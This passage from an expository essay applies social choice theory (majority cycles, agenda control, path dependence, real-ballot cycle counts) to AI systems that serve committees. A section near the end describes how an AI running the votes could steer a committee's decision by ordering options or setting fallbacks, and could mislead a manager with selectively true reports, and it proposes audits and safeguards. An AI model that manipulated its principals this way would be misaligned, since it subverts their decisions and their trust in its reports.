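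In response to the argument from cycles, Lupia and McCubbins argue that Arrow's theorem does not establish how often failures occur, so it cannot by itself show that any particular law lacks majority support. They go too far when they suggest that a rule might work for every profile but one, since majority voting fails for more than one profile even in a committee of three.

Tan (2024), in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, adds that the same mathematics applies to elections and to courts with several judges. Arrow wrote that a failure shared by every procedure "does not serve as a sharp distinction". A lawyer who trusts elections therefore needs another reason to dismiss legislative intent. This argument makes legislative intent as respectable as elections, but doesn't make either coherent.

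The argument from different reasons is harder to answer, and it applies even when majorities never cycle. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, notes that many otherwise opposed schools of legal thought agree that Congress has no subjective intention on the difficult questions that reach the courts. Tan thinks legislators can adopt an intention by voting for a bill whose purpose someone has explained. After an Australian court read part of the country's Migration Act narrowly, the responsible minister introduced an amendment and told parliament that it would make the Act's rules on fair procedure apply to all visa applications. On Tan's view, the majority that passed the amendment also adopted that aim. A committee could do the same by attaching a statement of purpose to each resolution and voting on both together.

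Doerfler thinks both sides are mistaken to look for a sum of individual attitudes. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit even if most of its members have never heard of the case, because they have agreed to let its chief lawyer decide such things. Members of Congress have not agreed to treat a bill's sponsors as the authority on its meaning. Doerfler concludes that legislative intent is a useful fiction, in which judges read a statute as if one person had written it.

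Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, look instead to the legislature's record. They regard the legislature as an agent whose intention in passing a statute depends on how the statute fits the legislature's other commitments, including those earlier members made. *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* (2025) objects that legislatures are not complex enough to have intentions of their own. This objection presumably applies even more strongly to a committee of three with a dozen resolutions.

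An AI can use several of these ideas without deciding which theory is correct. It can read the statement of purpose, check the record, and ask what a sensible author of the resolution would want done about the fault. None of this requires the group to rank all its options. But the more the system relies on an imaginary author, the more its own idea of a sensible person determines the answer. Doerfler's company suggests a better arrangement, in which the members agree beforehand on who can settle such questions. The system can also usually ask the people who passed the resolution, unlike a judge reading an old statute.

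### Plans with uncertain results

Planning is more demanding, because the system must decide how much of one good thing to give up for another, such as whether to spend an extra month on testing or launch earlier with a higher risk of faults. The standard method is to choose the plan with the highest expected utility. This requires a transitive ranking, because no set of numbers can represent a cycle. The objection's first premise is therefore true for this kind of planning.

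Even a group with consistent preferences about outcomes can have inconsistent preferences about plans. *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* describes cases in which majorities become intransitive once the options include gambles. Suppose the committee's members have these utilities, and the system proposes a trial that is equally likely to end in release or in cancellation:

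| | Release | Delay | Cancel | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Member 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without the trial, the rankings are single-peaked and the majority's order is delay, release, cancel. Adding the trial creates a cycle, because members 1 and 3 prefer the trial to delay, members 1 and 2 prefer release to the trial, and members 2 and 3 prefer delay to release. Single-peaked rankings of definite outcomes therefore prevent majority cycles among those outcomes, but not necessarily among an AI's risky plans.

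However, the system's ranking need not be one that the group already has. The committee could vote to adopt an objective, such as maximising profit while treating each serious fault as a loss of 50 units, which would give the system a consistent ranking of plans. A vote on one such number is also fairly safe, because the members' preferences are likely to be single-peaked, so the median member's preferred value would win.

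This works only for the trade-offs that the objective covers. If the group has to set several numbers, choosing the median for each may produce a combination that a majority dislikes. If the group also wants its ranking of gambles to respect unanimous preferences, then by Harsanyi's theorem it must use a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and it must agree on the weights.

### One person with conflicting criteria

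The objection assumes that a single human principal would be more coherent than a group. May (1954) gives some reason to doubt this in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*. Using experimental evidence and theoretical argument, he claimed that people's actual preferences in many economic situations are not even approximately transitive, because people use conflicting criteria.

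Suppose one person owns the software company and judges the options by three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | release | delay | cancel |
| Reputation | delay | cancel | release |
| Workload | cancel | release | delay |

If the owner prefers whichever option does better on at least two criteria, the owner's preferences form the same cycle as the committee's. The linguist Timothy Grinsell, whose argument Doerfler describes, used this kind of case against Shepsle. People combine several criteria when they apply words such as "healthy", which can produce cycles, yet nobody concludes that individuals have no intentions. Grinsell thought that individual and legislative intent "stand or fall together".

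The parallel is good enough to show that an AI can still serve a principal whose preferences occasionally cycle, since a human assistant can work for an owner like this one for years. The parallel also weakens the case for replacing a committee with a single director just to get consistent preferences.

An owner who notices a cycle in their own preferences can resolve it by deciding that reputation matters twice as much as workload. In the committee, however, each member already has consistent preferences, so none of them has a mistake to correct, and giving member 2 twice as much weight as member 3 needs a justification that member 3 could accept. A group's cycle therefore raises a question of fairness as well as consistency, because a member who loses a vote is a person who can object, not just a criterion that was given less weight.

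### Acting on an incomplete ranking

A system could also plan without a complete ranking. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems which make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objectives that rank every outcome. Arrow's theorem is the model for this argument but not its basis. Eckersley sets it aside because some of its assumptions may not apply to AI systems. (One of those he names, that voters should have no reason to lie, belongs to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and not to Arrow's.)

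His main theorems start from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. In the simplest case, which comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, four plausible principles lead to a cycle:

1. Some population in which everyone is equally and extremely happy is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have lives barely worth living.
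2. Making those happy people slightly happier, and adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.
3. If the number of added people is large enough, it is at least as good to give everyone the same low level of welfare, slightly above that of the added people.
4. Raising everyone in that equal population by a small amount makes things better.

The last three principles imply that the final population is better than the original one, even though its members' lives are still barely worth living, but the first principle implies that the original is at least as good.

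Eckersley proposes letting the system be uncertain about some of these comparisons. His results apply to any cycle of comparisons that the system should respect, including the committee's. In one version, the system may regard pairs of options as incomparable, and it must do so for at least two pairs in the cycle. If it accepted that release is better than delay and delay better than cancel, transitivity would commit it to preferring release to cancel, so it would contradict the third majority rather than suspend judgment on it.

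In the other version, the system assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Any ranking violates at least one of the n comparisons in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each comparison add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/n. If the system gives each committee member's ranking a probability of one third, it violates each majority preference with a probability of one third, and no other assignment can make the largest of these probabilities lower.

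Eckersley hopes that uncertainty will also make powerful systems safer. He conjectures that an agent certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others who might interfere, and that an uncertain agent will usually leave them alone. He proves neither claim. An agent could be unsure how to rank two outcomes and still be certain that it needs more power to bring about either.

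The proposal also leaves open what the system should do when it cannot rank its options. Eckersley suggests that it might do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, look for a better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He admits that none is ideal. For the software committee, doing nothing means delay, which member 3 ranks last. If the system asks the committee, another round of majority votes will return the same cycle, so it would have to ask for something other than votes, such as a compromise or the members' reasons.

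A system with an incomplete ranking can lose money too. Suppose it regards release and cancel as incomparable, and is therefore willing to switch between them. It switches from release to cancel and later back again, paying one unit each time. It ends up with release and two units less, which is worse even by its own incomplete ranking. It could prevent this by keeping a record and refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up, though it could still pay to move from release to cancel and then to delay. If it switched only when the new option was definitely better, it would lose nothing, but it would stay with whichever option it started with.

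## Whether the person who orders the votes can choose the outcome

The software committee can always settle a choice between two options by majority, so it might vote on two of the three and then put the winner against the third, but somebody has to choose which two go first.

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| release beats delay | cancel beats release | cancel |
| delay beats cancel | release beats delay | release |
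| cancel beats release | delay beats cancel | delay |

The option that the organiser saves for the last vote wins, because it faces only the option that it can beat. This is path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of the comparisons. If member 1 runs the meeting, they can save release for last and get it after two votes in which everyone votes honestly. An AI system that schedules the votes has the same power, even without a vote of its own.

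Reordering two-way votes changes the result only when majorities cycle. A Condorcet winner beats every other option in a two-way vote, so the nine people in the earlier example would choose delay whatever the order. But the agenda also determines which options are voted on. If the organiser leaves delay off the list, cancel beats release by 5 to 4.

### Choices that do not depend on the route

Arrow's later defence of transitivity was that it makes a group's choice independent of the path, but he did not develop the idea. Plott (1973) gave it an exact form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he imagined a group that divides a long list into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses again among the winners. The procedure is path independent if every division leads to the same final choice. Write C(S) for whatever the group chooses from a set S, which may be several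 tied options. Then for all sets A and B,

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

The sets may overlap. If the committee starts with {release, delay} and {delay, cancel}, majorities pick release and delay, and release wins the final vote between those two. If it starts with {release, cancel} and {delay, cancel}, majorities pick cancel and delay, and delay wins the final vote.

A full group ranking would prevent the person who orders the votes from choosing the outcome, but it is enough for the group's strict preferences to be transitive. Suppose the group always chooses the options that no other available option beats. Any option that loses to another also loses to one that nothing on the whole list beats. We can find that unbeaten option by starting with whatever beat the loser, moving to whatever beats that, and so on. By transitivity, each option we reach also beats the loser, and the search must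 end because the list is finite and contains no cycle. The unbeaten option survives every round, so it eliminates the loser in the final round if no earlier round has. The final choice is therefore the same whatever the order of the votes, even if ties are not transitive.

Besides the vetoes that Gibbard identified, this solution requires the group to carry tied options forward. In the earlier two-person example of Sen's rule, cancel tied with both release and delay. An organiser might break the tie between release and cancel in favour of cancel, then break the tie between cancel and delay in favour of delay. The system would then delay the product, although both people would rather release it.

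### A chain of majorities to any point

Three options allow an organiser at most three results. When options vary continuously, the possibilities are much wider, as McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved. His theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Each option is a point in a space of two or more dimensions.
- Each member has an ideal point and prefers options that are nearer to it.
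- No option is unbeaten, so whatever the group adopts, some majority prefers another point.

Under these assumptions, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, with each point beating the one before it.

The third assumption nearly always holds. A median line is a line through a two-dimensional space with no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. With an odd number of members, a point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. When three members' ideal points form a triangle, all three sides are median lines and no point lies on all three, so every point can be beaten.

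The theorem applies to the earlier example of an assistant's caution and initiative, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Member 1's ideal was caution 1 and initiative 0, member 2's was 4 and 2, and member 3's was 1 and 4. Suppose the assistant now has caution 3 and initiative 2, and an organiser proposes three changes in turn.

| Caution, initiative | Distance from member 1 | Distance from member 2 | Distance from member 3 | In favour of the change |
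|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 (current) | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | |
| 1, 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1 and 3 |
| 2, 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1 and 2 |
| 4, 4 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2 and 3 |

Every change passes by 2 to 1, and every member likes the final settings less than the original ones.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show how to build a step in such a chain. If the current point is reflected across a median line, any point between it and its reflection wins a majority against it, because everyone on the line or beyond it is nearer to the new point. In the example, the line through the ideals of members 1 and 3 is a median line at caution 1. Reflecting the current setting across this line changes caution from 3 to −1, so both members will support any caution between those values if initiative stays at 2.

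When no point is unbeaten, there is always a median line with the current point and the centre of the group on the same side. Reflecting the current point across that line gives a point further from the centre. An organiser can repeat this step until the group has moved well beyond the target, which then wins the last vote because it is much closer to the centre.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to almost any two points under much weaker assumptions. It requires only that members have continuous utilities and that no two members' preferences coincide locally.

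### How long the chain must be

The theorem guarantees that a chain exists but doesn't specify its length. To measure how hard such chains are to build, Feld and colleagues used the yolk, the smallest circle that meets every median line. Its centre is roughly the middle of the group's opinions. Its radius, r, is zero when the members' ideals are balanced so that an unbeaten point exists, and it grows as they depart from that balance.

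One vote can move the group at most 2r further from the centre, where r is the yolk's radius. If r were 0.1 on the caution and initiative scales, moving two units outward would take at least ten votes, and the proposals would have to jump back and forth across the space. Reaching any point nearer the centre than the current one takes at most two votes. Majority voting therefore pulls towards the centre even when it cycles, and the pull weakens gradually as the yolk grows.

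Moving outward is even harder when the size of each change is limited. In one of Feld and colleagues' examples, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may move more than six units. An organiser who starts 10 units from the centre can get at most about 0.6 units further out in one vote, and one who starts 30 units away can get at most about 0.2 units further.

The yolk is expected to be small, compared with the spread of opinion, when there are many voters. The three members in the example have a yolk with a radius of about 1.1 on a four-point scale, so they get little protection from the person who orders the votes.

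The theorem also assumes that the organiser knows everyone's preferences and that members will vote for any improvement, however slight. In the last vote on the assistant, member 3 gains less than 0.2 units. If member 3 doesn't think that gain is worth a change, the chain stops one step short of the result everybody dislikes.

### A flying club and committees of five

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried agenda control on a large flying club they belonged to, which was about to vote on the size and composition of its fleet. They had their own preferences about the fleet, and *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) is about the agenda they designed to steer the purchase. The paper starts from the observation that groups facing many alternatives often narrow the range first and then choose from what remains.

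This kind of narrowing can defeat even a Condorcet winner. Suppose someone asks the nine people in the earlier software example, "Shall we settle this today?" Four want to release and three want to cancel, so seven say yes and delay drops out. Cancel then beats release by 5 to 4, although delay would have beaten either in a head-to-head vote. This can happen even though the majorities contain no cycle and the question sounds procedural.

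In the companion paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) concluded that controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range. The flying club's meeting is good evidence that organisers can use the theory on people who care about the result, but a single case can't show how often they would succeed.

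*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) reports experiments in which committees of five chose a point in a two-dimensional space by majority rule. The experimenters fixed each member's preferences by attaching a payoff to every point. When there was a point that no other could beat in a majority vote, it predicted the results better than any rival theory from economics, sociology, political science or game theory. When there was no such point, the results were still less erratic than some theorists had suggested. Committees with high stakes behaved quite differently from those with low stakes, which is a reason to distrust experiments whose participants have nothing to gain.

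*Experiments on the Core* (1981), however, found that when members could talk freely, the existence of an unbeaten point did not by itself determine the committee's choice. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reused two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences but had each committee decide repeatedly, and the results drifted away from the unbeaten point. The decisions of a committee that directs an AI system for years may therefore be less settled than a single sitting suggests.

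Control over when a meeting ends also matters. Other experimenters gave groups of five the same kinds of preferences and varied who could end the meeting. When only the chair could end it, the results suited the chair better, and voting sometimes took more than three times as many rounds.

### Members who look ahead

So far the members have voted for whichever of the two options they prefer. If they know the whole agenda and one another's preferences, they can look ahead, as they could with the three costly switches. Suppose the software committee will vote on release against delay and then put the winner against cancel. Everyone can see that release would lose to cancel and that delay would beat cancel. The first vote therefore decides between cancel and delay, so member 1 votes for delay despite preferring release, and delay wins.

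If the members look ahead, the result changes from cancel to delay. With the same foresight, holding back release leads to cancel, and holding back delay leads to release. An organiser who knows that the members will look ahead can therefore still get any of the three results.

Foresight helps more when there are more options. Option A covers option B if A beats B and everything that B beats. (When ties are possible, A must also beat or tie everything that B ties.) The uncovered set is the set of options that no other option covers. Shepsle and Weingast proved that if the organiser must announce the agenda in advance and the members look ahead, the result can't be an option that the status quo covers.

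The earlier committee with a limited trial as its fourth option shows the difference. Delay beats both trial and cancel, while trial beats only cancel, so delay covers trial. Suppose delay is the status quo and the organiser proposes release, then cancel, then trial. Members who vote honestly at each stage will adopt all three in turn and end up with trial, although a majority prefers delay to trial. Members who look ahead will see that adopting cancel leads to trial. Member 3 prefers release to trial and so votes against cancel, and the committee stays with release.

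Three options in a cycle are all uncovered, so the original committee does not get this protection. In the spatial model, Feld and colleagues report that the restriction keeps the result within 4r of the status quo's distance from the centre, where r is the radius of the yolk, so the limit is tight only if the yolk is small. Members also can't look ahead if the organiser reveals each proposal only after the previous vote.

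### Rules that fix the agenda

Parliaments in the British and American traditions normally vote on the status quo last, so whatever survives the earlier votes must then beat it. If the committee's status quo is delay, only release can replace it, whatever order the organiser chooses for the earlier votes.

This still leaves the organiser free to pick among the options that beat the status quo. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, modelled an extreme case in which a setter proposes a public budget and voters can only accept or reject it. Suppose the median member of a group wants an AI system to spend 50 hours a month on a project and likes other amounts less the further they are from 50. If rejection means 20 hours, the median member will accept anything between 20 and 80. If rejection means no hours, the upper limit rises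 to nearly 100.

The setter has power because no one else can make a proposal, and that power grows as the fallback gets worse. It doesn't come from a cycle, since these preferences are single-peaked and 50 is the Condorcet winner. Single-peaked preferences don't protect voters from the setter unless someone else can propose 50.

Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered a different restriction, voting on one dimension at a time. Under this rule, the organiser of the three votes on caution and initiative could still move the assistant from caution 3 to caution 1. The rule would forbid the next proposal because it changed both settings, so the group would stay at caution 1 and initiative 2, the median of the members' ideals on each scale.

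Power over the outcome then passes to whoever defines the dimensions. Suppose the organiser instead asks what the two settings should add up to and how far caution should exceed initiative. The median answers are 5 and 1, so caution is set to 3 and initiative to 2. The same three people, still answering honestly and voting on one dimension at a time, get a different assistant because the organiser divided the subject into different questions.

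The order of linked questions matters even if nobody proposes any options. In the earlier dispute over the faulty launch, one majority thought the fault was minor and another thought the date was important. These were the two conditions for going ahead, yet a majority opposed the launch. If an AI system asks about the two conditions first and treats the answers as binding, it launches. If it asks about the launch and then the fault, it must infer that the date is unimportant, and it might then refuse to pay for overtime even though a majority thinks the date is important.

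### One ballot for every option

Members can avoid a sequence of votes by ranking every option on one ballot. For Condorcet's 60 voters, a series of two-way votes can elect A, B or C, depending on which option comes last. A Borda count of the same voters' rankings elects B.

However, the group must count the points only once. If it uses the Borda count to eliminate one option from each pair, the count is the same as a majority vote, and the order of the votes can again affect the outcome. Even with a single ballot, whoever compiles the list of options and whoever chooses the counting rule have some power over the outcome. For example, removing a losing option can change the Borda winner.

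### When an AI system runs the votes

An AI system that serves a committee may draft the options, decide when to ask, and report the answers. It can also overcome some of the practical obstacles that McKelvey's organiser faces. A human chair rarely knows everyone's preferences in detail, but a system with access to the members' past messages could estimate them and search thousands of possible chains of votes. The mathematical limits still apply, but they are loose for small committees with wide disagreements.

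The system can influence the result without having any aim of its own. Suppose it presents the software committee's options in alphabetical order. The committee first votes between cancel and delay, delay wins, and release then beats delay. Release will win whenever the committee has these preferences, just as if the system had favoured it. A system trained to make proposals that people approve could have a less predictable effect. It might learn to suggest whatever change is likely to pass, and so lead the committee through a series of majority votes without aiming at any particular outcome.

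Steering is deliberate when the system, or whoever configured it, chooses the agenda because of the outcome it leads to. An auditor can't detect this from one decision, since people vote honestly and the order may be accidental, so it would be better to examine many. If the majorities cycled over three options in 30 cases, and the system held back the option most profitable to its developer until the last vote in 25 of them, chance would be a poor explanation.

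The committee has reason to guard against accidental agendas as well as planned ones, because both bind its members equally. It can start by having the system collect full rankings and look for a Condorcet winner. With ten options, this takes 45 comparisons, whereas a series of two-way votes can be held in more than 1.8 million different orders. If there is a Condorcet winner, the system can adopt it without considering the order of votes. If there is none, the system should report that and apply a rule the committee chose beforehand.

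Drawing the order at random is another possibility, but it gives each option in a three-way cycle a one-in-three chance of winning. Unlike a maximal lottery, it therefore ignores the size of the majorities.

The system could mislead a manager dishonestly while making only true statements. For example, it could report that the committee prefers cancelling to releasing by 2 to 1 but omit that the committee prefers delaying to cancelling by the same margin. Reporting every majority margin would prevent this, and three options have only three margins.

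The committee should also decide what happens if it rejects a proposal or doesn't answer. In a single take-it-or-leave-it vote, the software committee would choose cancel over release, delay over cancel, and release over delay. A system that sets both the proposal and the fallback can therefore produce any of the three results. A message such as "approve the delay by five o'clock or the product is cancelled" sets both.

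The most important safeguard is probably to let any member add an option or reword a question before the vote. Reordering two-way votes can change the outcome only when majorities cycle, but leaving out the best compromise or offering a single proposal can change it even when the group's preferences are consistent. A member might misuse this right to unsettle a result by adding an option like the risky trial in an earlier example, which created a cycle in a committee that had none. But the other members could respond with proposals of their own, which they can't do if only the system writes the list.

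## How often majorities cycle in practice

The power that comes from setting the order of two-way votes depends on how often majorities cycle, and so does much of the objection that a vote gives an AI nothing coherent to serve. Cycles seem fairly common in calculations about imaginary voters but rare in counts of real ballots.

### Voters who rank at random

The usual calculation assumes "impartial culture", in which each voter independently picks one of the possible rankings, all equally likely. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6 per cent.

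The rate is higher for large electorates. Give each voter a score of +1 for preferring A to B and −1 for the reverse, and do the same for B over C and C over A. With many voters, each of the three totals roughly follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Two of the six rankings give the same score on any two of these comparisons and four give opposite scores, so the correlation between the totals is −1/3. Majorities cycle when all three totals have the same sign, and the standard formula for normal distributions puts the probability at

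1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088,

or 8.8 per cent.

With an odd number of voters, adding a fourth option to three doubles the chance that there is no Condorcet winner. Let p be the chance that a given three options form a cycle. Four options contain four sets of three, so the average number of three-way cycles is 4p. Let s be the chance that three options form a cycle and all beat the fourth. Reversing every ballot makes the fourth option the Condorcet winner and leaves the other three in a cycle, so this pattern also has chance s. The only other pattern with cycles has two three-way cycles and no Condorcet winner. If its chance is t, then 4p = 2s + 2t, so the chance of no Condorcet winner, s + t, is 2p. That is 11.1 per cent for three voters and about 17.5 per cent for a large electorate.

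If voters rank many options at random, a majority cycle among some of them is almost certain. Thirty options can be divided into ten separate sets of three. With three voters, each set has a 1 in 18 chance of cycling, independently of the others. The chance that none of the ten cycles is therefore (17/18)¹⁰, or about 56 per cent, so the chance of at least one cycle among the 30 options is at least 44 per cent. With 120 options, it is at least 89 per cent.

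### Why real voters differ

Impartial culture produces so many cycles because it makes every contest close. If 10,000 people choose at random, a typical majority margin is about 100 votes. Suppose instead that each person has a 52 per cent chance of preferring A to B, and the same chance of preferring A to C. A's expected margin over each rival is then 400 votes, and A will almost always be the Condorcet winner.

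A large electorate can still produce a cycle. If a population is divided in the same proportions as Condorcet's 60 voters, a larger sample makes the cycle more certain. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) estimates by simulation that about 6 per cent of all the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three options produce a cycle. This estimate treats every division as equally plausible, but real voters share parties, information and ideas about which options are similar.

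Few researchers would defend these assumptions as a description of politics. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) quotes Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann, who concluded that none of 11 such models, including impartial culture, was based on a belief that it might describe actual elections. Real contests also tend to have fewer serious candidates, and a cycle at the top needs at least three options that can each beat another. *The Australian Vote* (2025) notes that genuine three-candidate contests are much less common than its own model of elections implies.

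### Counts from real ballots

The newest large count comes from Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, who looked for a Condorcet winner in four collections of ranked ballots.

| Collection | Number of votes held | Average options | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
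| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The American collection includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. The averages for online polls cover only polls that had a Condorcet winner. Excluding the polls, 16 of the 1,936 elections (0.8 per cent) had no Condorcet winner. If large electorates had ranked even four candidates at random in each election, about 340 would have had none.

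These figures count elections without a Condorcet winner, so they miss cycles among options that all lose to a Condorcet winner, and they include elections in which an exact tie left no option ahead of every rival. Such ties are far more likely among 33 voters than among 70,000, so the 26 per cent for online polls overstates how often a cycle ran through the leading options. The polls still give reason not to apply the election figures to small groups with many options.

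*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) covers only elections in which no candidate won more than half the first-place votes, because a candidate with such a majority is always a Condorcet winner. Of the 182 elections it collected, 181 had a Condorcet winner. The paper also describes research by Regenwetter and others that used the psychologists' ballots to generate tens of thousands of artificial elections. Instant runoff very rarely failed to elect a Condorcet winner when there was one, but this doesn't show how often there was none.

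Some groups must choose several options at once, as a public does when it selects principles for a chatbot. The equivalent of a Condorcet winner is then a Condorcet committee, a set of winners who each beat everyone left out head to head. Most Scottish council elections fill several seats, and according to *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023), 18 of 1,079 (1.7 per cent) had no Condorcet committee of the required size. Choosing several winners therefore did not make the problem much more common.

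Results vary more outside politics. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a collection that includes sports results as well as votes. In 86 per cent of cases one option beat every other, and in another 8 per cent some option tied with at least one other but lost to none. For rankings of cities, the figures were 37 and 28 per cent, so in about a third of cases every city lost to another.

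### A cycle in Minneapolis

In Graham-Squire and McCune's collection, only the 2021 election for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council had no Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune removed the weaker candidates, which left the following ballots.

| First choice | Gordon next | Arab next | Worlobah next | Neither of the others ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon | – | 801 | 1,177 | 822 |
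| Arab | 908 | – | 756 | 1,572 |
| Worlobah | 1,299 | 1,088 | – | 492 |

Arab beats Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beats Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beats Arab by 19. (Todd and Volić give the last margin as 15.) Worlobah won the election, which used instant runoff.

To find these majorities, Graham-Squire and McCune treated candidates a voter did not rank as tied for last. Almost a third of these voters ranked only one of the three. If the 822 who ranked only Gordon had chosen between the other two and favoured Arab by 421 to 401, Arab would have beaten both rivals. The ballots therefore don't show whether the voters' full preferences formed a cycle.

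The other American case in Todd and Volić's count is a 2022 election for the Oakland school board. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In both cities, the weakest majority in the cycle was tiny. Discarding it would elect Arab in Minneapolis and Hutchinson in Oakland, and would overrule the smallest possible majority. (Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the Minneapolis winner under ranked pairs and the Schulze rule, but their own margins give Arab.)

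### Riker's historical cases

Riker thought cycles were common in politics, but for many of his examples nobody had recorded full rankings. One example is a 1956 bill to provide federal money for building schools. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House passed the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker argued that a majority also preferred the original bill to no bill, which would complete a cycle.

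The House never voted on that comparison. Suppose it consisted of three equal blocs with these rankings:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amended bill | original bill | no bill |
| 2 | original bill | no bill | amended bill |
| 3 | no bill | amended bill | original bill |

The majorities cycle, as Riker claimed. But suppose bloc 2 instead ranked no bill first, then the original bill, then the amended one. The House would still have passed the amendment and rejected the amended bill, but having no bill would have been the Condorcet winner. The recorded votes fit both rankings. They may not show which version of the bill members preferred either, because opponents of any federal aid had a reason to support an amendment that would drive away the bill's southern supporters.

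Mackie re-examined this case and Riker's others in *Democracy Defended*. He disputed the rankings Riker had attributed to the people involved, and concluded that almost every published example of a political cycle was questionable. His criticism shows how little a few roll calls reveal, but it cannot prove that the House had no cycle in 1956. Complete ballots are better evidence. Those from Minneapolis and Oakland suggest that cycles sometimes occur in politics, and the other 536 American elections suggest that Riker greatly overestimated how often.

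### How often rules break Arrow's conditions

A rule that avoids cycles can still violate independence, and it can do so even when majorities are perfectly consistent. Researchers such as Dougherty and Heckelman have studied how often this happens. Sana and colleagues also measured how bad each violation is. They removed one candidate at a time from the Scottish elections and checked whether the others changed places in the group's ranking. With m candidates, their independence score is

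1 − (number of pairs that change places) / (m × (m − 1)(m − 2)/2).

A score of 1 means that no removal changed anything, and a score of 0 means that every removal reversed the whole order.

The 2022 election for Renfrewshire Ward 2 had five candidates. Removing one candidate at a time left six pairs to compare each time, or 30 in all. Two of the 30 pairs changed order under the Borda count, six under plurality voting, and eight under the single transferable vote, the version of instant runoff that fills several seats. The scores, which are the shares of pairs that kept their order, were 0.93, 0.80 and 0.73.

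Sana and colleagues also replaced Arrow's unanimity condition with a stricter test, since real voters are almost never unanimous. They looked for the pair of candidates on which the fewest voters agreed with the group's ranking. In Renfrewshire, the Borda count agreed with the majority on every pair. Plurality voting and the single transferable vote each contradicted the majority on two pairs, and on one of these only about 31 per cent of voters agreed with the result. Across all 1,070 elections, the Borda count most often scored highest on both measures.

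This supports the argument that breaking independence need not do much damage. But the scores cover the whole ranking, and an AI often needs only a winner. In Renfrewshire, Cathy McEwan came first under every rule. The Scottish elections also had no near-duplicate candidates like those language models produce, and the Borda count is most vulnerable to near-duplicates.

### Cycles as AI outputs multiply

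Elections have perhaps five or ten candidates, but a language model can answer a prompt in many more ways. Liu and colleagues studied majority cycles as the number of responses grows. They assumed that at least three evaluators independently rank all the responses, without ties. In one version every ranking is equally likely. The other uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and its chance of being an evaluator's favourite is proportional to that weight. The evaluator then chooses second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on.

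If the weights stay between fixed limits and the number of evaluators doesn't change, the probability of at least one cycle among n responses is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 very quickly as n grows. The argument about separate sets of three shows why this happens, since every new set is another chance for a cycle.

A cycle among poor responses would do little harm. The more worrying result is that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of responses, n, grows. Liu and colleagues proved that, apart from slowly changing factors, the chance of having one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with three evaluators, and almost in proportion to 1/n with many. With three evaluators, 100 times as many responses would make a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely. Their simulations, with up to six evaluators and 400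 responses, matched the predicted rates, but they used artificial rankings and so did not test the assumptions about people.

These assumptions have some basis in how developers train models. Halpern and colleagues describe the possible responses as effectively unlimited, while only a small group of evaluators compares them. But in the Luce model the cycles come from having so few evaluators. The chance that an evaluator prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. In a large enough public, a majority would therefore prefer whichever response has the higher weight, and weights cannot form a cycle. Unless some weights are equal, the theorem describes cycles that arise by chance in a small panel, even though the larger public has consistent majorities. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of evaluators and responses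 grow together.

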